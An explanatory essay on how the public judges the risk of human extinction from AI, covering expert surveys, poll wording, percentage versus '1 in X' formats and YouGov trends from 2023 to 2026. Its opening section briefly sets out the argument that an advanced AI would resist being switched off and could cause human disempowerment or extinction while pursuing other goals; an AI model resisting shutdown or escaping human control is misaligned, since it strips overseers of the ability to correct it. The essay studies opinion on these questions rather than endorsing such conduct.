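# How the public forms and changes its beliefs about extinction from AI

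## What is AI extinction risk, and what does it mean to study the public's view of it?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Some researchers also include permanent and severe disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public about this risk, and large shares of respondents have said that AI could end humanity. Researchers who study those answers are studying perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge something to be, whatever the actual danger. For smoking or flying, researchers can compare people's judgements with death records and see who overestimates the risk. No such record exists for AI extinction, so researchers study what people believe and why, and leave open whether they are right.

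The claim behind AI extinction risk is that companies may one day build AI systems that outdo people at nearly every task, including planning and scientific research. If such a system pursued goals that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it, and everyone could die.

Supporters of the claim think AI could cause extinction without being malicious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human bodies consist of useful resources and people need many more to stay alive, so a powerful system with other uses for those resources could quickly cause extinction. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote that the more probable danger was a system that does not care about people either way and wipes them out while pursuing another goal. Both passages appear in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Supporters also argue that a system with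 almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal afterwards. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route, in which people gradually lose control of one social system after another.

Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument. Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher expects a machine that can outperform humans at everything. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) expect smaller disasters to come first and push governments to adopt protective rules before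 anything worse can happen.

### How the claim reached the public

Philosophers and computer scientists had argued for years about the risk of extinction from AI. The debate reached a mass audience in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, through two short documents.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures. The dangers it lists are propaganda, the automation of jobs, the loss of control of civilisation, and machine minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "extinction" does not appear in the body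 of the letter.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Some newspapers asked whether the company heads had signed for publicity or to shape regulation in their own favour. The campaign used public opinion from its first day, when the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

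The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. A person who put the chance at 1% could still sign it, because a 1% chance of losing everyone might well deserve the attention that governments give to pandemics. Pollsters later put the same sentence to the public, and agreeing with it does not show that a respondent thinks extinction is likely.

### What AI researchers estimate

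Journalists often compare public opinion with one survey of experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The team randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its main extinction question. The journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also reports the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

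| Outcome to which respondents gave a probability | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

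The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the 1,321 people who saw the first version gave 5% or more. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very high figures, which raise the mean without moving the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. Headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction therefore give the midpoint of a very wide range of answers. Extinction through loss of control cannot be likelier than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet in the table, the question about loss of control drew the higher answers, which shows that wording affects experts' answers too.

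Several researchers told Scientific American that they distrusted the survey. Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a doomer's point of view. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill anyone. Others were concerned that some of the survey's funders have backed campaigns about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who did not answer her invitation, speculated that the survey drew more junior researchers because they get less e-mail or are keen to be heard. However, Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to the chance that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

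A related worry is that researchers alarmed about AI were the most likely to take part, but Grace (2025) answers this well in *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is a weaker answer to Dietterich's more basic complaint that most respondents were guessing and had not analyzed the risk carefully. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, acknowledging that their respondents know AI research but, as far as anyone can tell, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

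The 2023 figures are three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from a round she ran in 2024 were coming soon, but Kauk still used the 2023 round as his expert benchmark in November 2026. Newer expert surveys cover other questions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, which is an opinion about policy rather than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

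Estimates of the risk also depend on which experts are asked. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Insiders call a personal estimate like this a "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists values from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It lists 10–20% for Hinton, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives his estimate as 50%. The estimates differ partly because people mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human control over society, and notes that no scientific method can determine the probability that AI will kill everyone.

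Kauk put the first version of the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He suspects that the models repeat published human estimates, and warns that they may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

Researchers therefore can't study public opinion in the simplest way, by marking each answer against the experts'. A respondent who says 0.5% is close to the superforecasters, and one who says 20% is within the range given for Hinton. Researchers can still ask how people arrive at a figure, whether it is consistent with their other answers, and what changes it.

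### Likelihood, concern and priority

Polls on AI extinction measure three different things, which news reports often conflate. Likelihood is how probable a person thinks extinction is, concern is how much it worries them, and priority is how urgent they find it compared with other issues.

Imagine that a bus driver named Dana tells an interviewer there is a 30% chance of AI killing everyone this century, which is far above the median researcher's figure. When the interviewer asks which problems the government should deal with first, she names rent, hospital waiting times and crime, but not AI. Two pollsters could record her answers correctly and still describe her views differently, because one who asked only about likelihood would count her among the alarmed, while one who asked only about priorities would never learn that she had thought about AI.

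AI researchers show a similar pattern. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, as an open question, and about 3% named existential risk. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. The 3% measures how many researchers put existential risk first among their worries, so it is compatible with the 5% median for likelihood. A researcher who thinks extinction 10% likely and worries about it a good deal, but worries slightly more about misinformation, isn't counted. The result is therefore a weaker corrective to media hype about extinction than Karanam takes it to be in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*.

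Concern is the hardest of the three to interpret. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to rate how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, but could not tell whether a high rating meant that a scenario seemed probable or disastrous. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, suspected that a question in their first experiment had the same problem, so in later experiments they asked separately how likely an outcome was and how large its impact would be. Their participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, but about equal in impact.

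### How polls work

Pollsters estimate what millions of people think from the answers of a thousand or so, and the results depend heavily on how those people were recruited. For a probability panel, the pollster draws people at random, often from a list of home addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who signed up, usually for small payments. Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, and many experiments use them. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, recruited their 10,800 participants through Prolific, a website that offers such a panel. Weighting corrects for a sample that doesn't match the population. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, the pollster gives each of their answers double weight. The margin of error is how far a result may be from the true figure because of chance in who was selected.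 For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 50%, it is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 respondents and about 6 for a subgroup of 250. The formula doesn't account for errors caused by badly worded questions or by a sample with too many people who are enthusiastic about the topic.

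Kestin and Soares (2026) give a clear example of such a sample in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people in their main analysis agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence. In earlier surveys, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The dates differ, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience was self-selected, which probably explains most of the gap. Weighting by age or education could not correct for this, because people who choose to attend a talk about extinction differ from others of the same age and education in the opinion that the survey measures.

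Even when a survey has a sound sample, its elicitation format can change the answers enormously, because the numbers involved are so small and unfamiliar. The elicitation format is the form in which the survey asks for a judgement, which may be a percentage, a "1 in X" chance, a rating or a pick from a list.

### Three lines of research on risk

Researchers who want to explain the answers can draw on three older bodies of work, none of which began with AI.

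In the psychometric paradigm, psychologists ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few dimensions that summarise the ratings. The best known are dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which is high for those that seem new and poorly understood. For AI, the questions are whether people think it has these features and whether those who do are the ones who fear it.

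Research on optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence warrants, may help explain why respondents like Dana, who think extinction is fairly likely, leave it off a list of urgent problems.

Research on the social amplification of risk examines how media, institutions and groups make a danger seem larger or smaller to the public. For example, CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar fears. The question is whether a story like this alarms the people who see it, and how long the alarm lasts.

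## How likely do people think AI extinction is, and how much does the question decide the answer?

The share of people who see AI as a danger to human survival varies widely between polls. When Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked British adults to list likely causes of human extinction, 9% mentioned AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The surveys come from different countries and years, but the bigger difference is that the British respondents had to think of AI themselves, while the Americans were asked about it directly.

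The table below lists seven polls from the lowest figure to the highest. The five in the middle are all American. Two are by the polling firm YouGov, published in an April 2023 article and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A third comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reported a Yahoo/YouGov poll, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll that the firm Public First ran for Politico. Text in quotation marks is the published wording, and the rest is paraphrased.

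| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024, 1,452 British adults | List three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" within 100 years | 9% named AI |
| YouGov | August 2025, 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of these are "the most likely to cause human extinction? Please select up to three" | 16% picked robots or AI |
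| The Argument | May–June 2026, 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said likely |
| YouGov | April 2023, 1,000 US adult citizens | How concerned are you, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
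| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

News may explain part of the spread. The warnings from Anthropic researchers that CBS News reported came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the story on 9 September, and Public First began its interviews four days later. But YouGov's figures of 16% and 53% come from the same country only ten weeks apart, in the year before these warnings.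 The share of alarmed Americans is unlikely to have tripled in ten weeks, so the two questions probably measured different things.

### Naming causes and picking them from a list

The lowest figures come from questions that ask people to choose among possible causes of extinction. In August 2025 YouGov let people pick up to three of eleven causes. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). Dana, the bus driver who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, would not be counted in that 16% if she thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were more likely. Someone who thinks extinction from any cause is nearly impossible could still pick AI as one of the least unlikely causes. The question therefore shows how AI ranks against other causes, but the result is compatible with almost any level of belief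 in extinction.

Rethink Priorities gave respondents three blank spaces to fill in rather than a list to choose from. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies into categories, then checked the sorting by hand. Of the respondents, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Nine percent named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters. Rethink Priorities also cites an earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI without prompting.

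When YouGov showed Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted in a later Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids were all picked from the list less often than they were named in the open question. Rethink Priorities points out that its respondents usually gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. That would lower most of YouGov's figures, but its figure for AI was still higher.

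One possible reason is that people don't think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the risk plausible. Another is that they do think of it but leave it out because they fear looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them. Rethink Priorities suggests both and calls both speculative. The first seems more likely, since people filling in an anonymous online form have little reason to be embarrassed. If it is right, pollsters partly create the belief they report. All of these surveys predate the news of 2026, and more people may now name AI unprompted.

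### What counts as likely

In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered US voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, compared with 53% of US adults in Yahoo/YouGov's. The difference in wording probably matters more than the difference in who was polled. "Destroy humanity", like "doom", can describe a ruined civilisation with survivors, while "extinction" means that nobody survives. The Yahoo/YouGov figure also combines "very likely" with "somewhat likely", and a person who puts the chance at one in five could reasonably choose "somewhat likely".

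In the Politico poll, 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, also reported in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. An editor could report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a risk of AI destroying humanity, depending on which answers are counted. The Express Tribune counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk (63%), and Sputnik counted everyone who saw any risk (78%). The superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% would presumably belong to Sputnik's 78%, although most of them are sceptics by the standards of this debate.

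Verbal ratings don't convert reliably to percentages either. In spring 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a verbal scale, and an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". In early June, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023) asked for a percentage instead. The median was 15%, so half the public would give 15% or more. If opinion didn't change between the surveys, at least 16% of Americans (66 + 50 − 100) would call extinction "not at all likely" while giving it a chance of 15% or more.

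Opinion may have shifted a little between April and June. The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement about extinction a few days before the June survey, and Elsey and Moss asked respondents about it, which could have raised the figures. But worry about AI, which they measured the same way both times, hardly changed. In April, 71% of people worried at most a little about AI's effects, and in June 68% did.

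### Concern about a possibility

Questions about concern produce some of the highest figures, partly because of an ambiguity that Grace and colleagues also met in their survey of researchers. Two people who both think the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 1,000 could give opposite answers. One might take the question to be about how much the danger troubles her, and answer "not at all concerned". The other might take it to be about how bad the outcome would be, and answer "very concerned", because few things could be worse than everyone dying. Asking about concern over a "possibility" makes the second reading easy, because the word already implies that extinction could happen.

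Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because a respondent can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without expecting it to kill anyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from about the same time, reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Both figures are below Quinnipiac's 73% for the whole country. Unless moderates are far more worried than either group, some of the gap probably comes from Quinnipiac's softer wording.

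YouGov has tested whether earlier questions affect the answers. In early April 2023 it asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. Just before that, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether developers should pause, and the pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people, dropping the intelligence question and moving the pause question later. This poll asked first about extinction from any cause, then presented AI as one of nine possible causes. The one in ten who called extinction from AI impossible were not asked how concerned they were. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

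That suggests the order of the questions made little difference, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Screening out people who thought extinction from AI impossible should, if anything, have lowered the figure. Asking about specific causes may have raised it. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of the sample were concerned about the end of the human race. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. A person who is concerned about one way for humanity to end ought to be at least as concerned about humanity ending at all. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be likelier than a broader event that includes it. AI researchers similarly gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control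 than to extinction from AI in general.

The second poll kept the ambiguous word "possibility", but it also asked about likelihood separately. It found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, close to the 46% who were concerned. The answers differed more for some other causes, such as an act of God, which 62% thought likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. People can evidently tell likelihood and concern apart when asked about both, so the easiest way to resolve the ambiguity is to ask both questions.

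Wording sometimes matters much less. In the same poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the signatories' fears, and 60% with those fears and the critics' reply. With only about 330 people per version, a difference of a few points could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the gap between 16% and 53%. One explanation is that people agree more about what supporting a six-month pause means than about what "likely", "concerned" and "destroy" mean.

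### Agreement with whatever a poll proposes

Some people agree with almost any statement in a survey. Researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence, and it inflates figures from polls where respondents judge only whether an alarming statement is true or likely.

The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 looks vulnerable to it. Respondents rated the likelihood of several statements about AI, and a majority found every one of the five that Android Central lists at least somewhat likely:

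| Statement about AI | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| It will be able to perform any intellectual task that a human can | 64% |
| It will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| It will keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence" | 61% |
| It will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
| It "will destroy humanity" | 53% |

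Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These expectations don't strictly contradict each other, because people lose control of many things less clever than they are, but they are an odd pair. Agreement bias is a natural explanation. Another is that people use "somewhat likely" loosely, for anything that might well happen. Either way, the 53% can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity.

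The bias doesn't explain every answer, though. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. People who agreed with everything would have rated the two equally. The 25% may be a rough guide to how many respondents will call almost any catastrophe likely, and AI, at 44%, was well above it. Only 2% chose aliens in the 2025 question, because respondents could pick only three of the eleven causes and so couldn't agree with them all. A pollster could measure the bias directly by asking half the sample whether they agree that AI will destroy humanity and the other half whether they agree that it will not, then checking whether the shares who agree add up to more than 100%.

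### Percentages and "1 in X" chances

Asking for a number avoids vague words like "likely", but it creates a bigger problem, which the Forecasting Research Institute discovered when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, which produced the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

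The institute first asked the graduates for percentages. Their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute showed people ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

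| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first ratio is 1/20 divided by 1/15,000,000, or 750,000. If the median respondent's 2% is right, extinction from AI is 6,000 times as likely as a person's death by lightning. If the 1 in 30 million is right, it is one-hundredth as likely. These answers came from the same pool of people, so a difference in who took part is a poor explanation for the gap.

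Asking for a percentage probably pushes answers up. A scale from 0 to 100 suggests that reasonable answers lie along it, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. A person who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 has to write 0.001% or choose between 0 and 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that other formats may work better below 1%, where percentages need decimals. Elsey and Moss's results show signs of this problem. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero.

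Some people also write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If a fifth of a sample did so, the mean would be at least 10% even if everybody else said zero. This is one reason to be wary of the 26% mean that Elsey and Moss report, which they warn may mislead. The median is safer, but it also varies between surveys. It was 15% in theirs and 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's. The institute surveyed only college graduates and also asked them for the total chance of extinction, which may have discouraged them from giving AI a large share.

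The "1 in X" format probably lowers people's estimates. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen (an effect called anchoring), and the institute's respondents had just seen several very small chances. Many people also know the phrase "1 in a million" from lotteries and freak accidents, and may use a number of that size to mean "very unlikely". Adding a zero takes almost no effort but makes the estimate ten times smaller. Some respondents may also have thought that a bigger X meant a bigger chance. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance, because 700 is the larger number. An alarmed respondent who made that mistake would have written a bigger X to show more alarm.

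The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result cannot show which had more effect. A better experiment would separate them by asking some people for percentages after showing them very small examples, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and asking others to fill in "1 in X" after showing them everyday ones, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five. If the examples mattered most, the first group's answers would fall sharply and the second group's would rise.

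There is some dispute about what the result means for other surveys. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cites the 750,000-fold gap as proof that a question's wording can bias answers enormously. A researcher who co-wrote the institute's report on that panel replied that the post conflates the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities with the broader effects of wording. The distinction is fair, because a format that fails for chances of one in a million may work well enough for chances of one in three, which are closer to what the panel mostly deals with. But the distinction is less helpful for polling the public about extinction, because nobody knows beforehand whether people think the probability is very low or moderate.

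### Do people hold a probability at all?

One view is that most people have no probability in mind until a pollster asks for one, and then build an answer from cues such as the scale, the examples and the earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's test is the strongest evidence for this. A person who believed in a 2% chance would write "1 in 50" in the other format, perhaps with some rounding, and the two answers would not differ by a factor of 600,000. The open questions also support this view, since few people seem to think about extinction from AI until someone raises it.

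But people's answers are too consistent to be made up at random. YouGov's two April 2023 polls both found 46%, although different questions came first, and in both polls older people were less concerned about AI than younger ones. AI ranked fifth of nine causes in Americans' concern in 2023, fifth on YouGov's British list that year and fifth on the American list in 2025, always behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Even the institute's two answer formats produced similar ratios. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and half of it when they gave "1 in X" chances.

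The two sets of evidence are consistent if people hold a rough judgement, such as "possible but unlikely, and less likely than nuclear war", and turn it into a number only when asked. They would then choose a number that seems low in the format offered, which is 1 or 2 for a percentage and one in several million for a "1 in X" chance. If so, the median answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million express the same belief, and neither measures it. Pollsters could test this by asking, without numbers, whether extinction from AI this century is more or less likely than, say, a particular person dying from lightning.

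Experts' estimates may depend less on the format of the question than the public's do. The specialists and superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' tournament spent four months trading arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. Their estimates seem to be views they had thought about and were prepared to defend. The estimates could still be inaccurate, and a different format might still change them, but most members of the public have never had to defend an estimate of the probability of extinction.

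From the evidence, I think the public has a real but loose opinion about AI extinction, and most of the precision in survey results comes from how the question is asked. A single figure, whether 9% or 73%, is therefore weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Changes in the answers to one fixed question are more informative, because the distortions caused by its wording should stay roughly the same from year to year.

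## How has public fear of AI extinction changed since 2023?

American concern about AI ending humanity was high in spring 2023, had fallen about ten points by the end of 2024, and had regained most of that loss by June 2025. By September 2026 it had probably passed its 2023 level. The main evidence is a question YouGov has repeated in the same words. Such questions are scarce, and Our World in Data, a research publication, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single date.

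### The extinction question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the first results, and YouGov asked the question again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the results from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two sets of results from 2025.

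| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Size not stated | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |
| September 2026 | Size not stated | National figure missing; 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

The early polls sampled all adults and the June 2025 poll sampled only citizens, but this probably matters little. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 sampled citizens and found the same 46% as the first. Non-citizens are also less than a tenth of American adults, so even if they were 20 points more concerned than citizens, leaving them out would lower the result by less than 2 points.

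A bigger problem is that the series has no reading from before April 2023. The first interviews took place twelve days after the pause letter, when AI was receiving heavy news coverage. The 46% may therefore have been a temporary peak, in which case the later fall was partly a return to normal.

By November 2023, the share who were concerned had fallen by only 3 points, but the share who were not at all concerned had risen by 6 points, from 17% to 23%.

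### How big a change has to be before it means anything

Even if opinion had not changed between March and June 2025, YouGov would have got slightly different results because it interviewed different people. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For the gap between the shares in two simple random samples, it is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who gave a particular answer and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents.

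Between March and June, concern rose from 37% to 43%. Assume that the March poll, like the one in June, had about 1,100 respondents:

√(0.37 × 0.63/1,100 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,100) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The rise of 6 points is then about 2.9 standard errors. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4 times in 1,000.

That calculation makes the rise look more certain than it is, because YouGov weights its samples and weighting adds error. In YouGov's August 2025 poll of 1,128 people, the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answer could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. The simple formula gives that poll a margin of error of 2.9 points. YouGov's published margin, which accounts for the weights, is 3.8 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 665 people.

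YouGov published a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the poll's standard error is 4/1.96, or about 2.0 points. If the March poll was equally precise, the standard error of the gap between the two polls is 2.0 × √2, or about 2.9 points. The same 6-point rise is then only 2.1 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100.

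The rise was therefore probably real, but a change much smaller than 6 points between two polls of this kind could easily be noise. The increase from 36% to 37% between December 2024 and March 2025 is not evidence of a real change. The evidence for the fall from 46% to 36% is much stronger. That fall is nearly five standard errors, even with the wider margin, because the first sample was so large. Combining the two low polls also strengthens the evidence for the later rise, since their average of 36.5% is 6.5 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, below the June figure.

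These calculations account only for chance. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, and if the panel had attracted more anxious people by June 2025, concern would have risen without anybody changing their mind. Other answers from the same two polls fit that explanation. The share of respondents who were very concerned rose by 5 points on each of four other issues: deepfakes (from 58% to 63%), dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact. These rises aren't independent evidence of a change in opinion, because the same people answered all the questions in each poll.

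But a generally gloomier sample should also have been gloomier about work, and this one was not. In June, 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. The share worried about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35%, the same as in July 2023.

The low reading of December 2024, by contrast, may come from a sample that was unusually relaxed about AI. MarketingProfs reports that 72% of respondents to that poll were unconcerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI. But the March 2025 poll found almost the same level of concern about extinction, so the dip doesn't depend on one sample.

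### After June 2025

The national figure for September 2026 is missing, but YouGov's results for liberals (61%) and conservatives (44%) allow a rough estimate. If liberals were a quarter of the sample, conservatives were three-eighths, and the remaining three-eighths fell somewhere between those two percentages, the national figure would be between 48% and 55%.

The estimate depends on that assumption about moderates and people with no stated ideology. If only 30% of them were concerned, far below either of the other groups, the national figure would be unchanged from June 2025, at 43%. If 38% were concerned, it would match the 46% of April 2023. Concern has therefore very likely risen since June 2025, and a new high is likely but less certain. Nearly all of the change since 2023 was among liberals.

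There is almost no data from the 15 months between those two readings. The closest substitute is a YouGov poll from early 2026, which found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so if people answered consistently, no more than 41% were concerned that AI would do so.

The technology result doesn't suggest that fear had risen far above its June 2025 level by early 2026, although people don't always answer consistently, as the conjunction fallacy in the April 2023 poll showed. If fear hadn't risen much by then, most of the later rise happened between spring and September 2026, a period that ended with public warnings from Anthropic researchers.

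The series doesn't show whether fear stayed up after September, because it has no figures for October, November or early December 2026. YouGov asked about AI on 5 November in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), but that question is much broader. People could become less afraid of extinction without becoming less negative about AI's effects on society, or the reverse.

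### Broader opinion of AI

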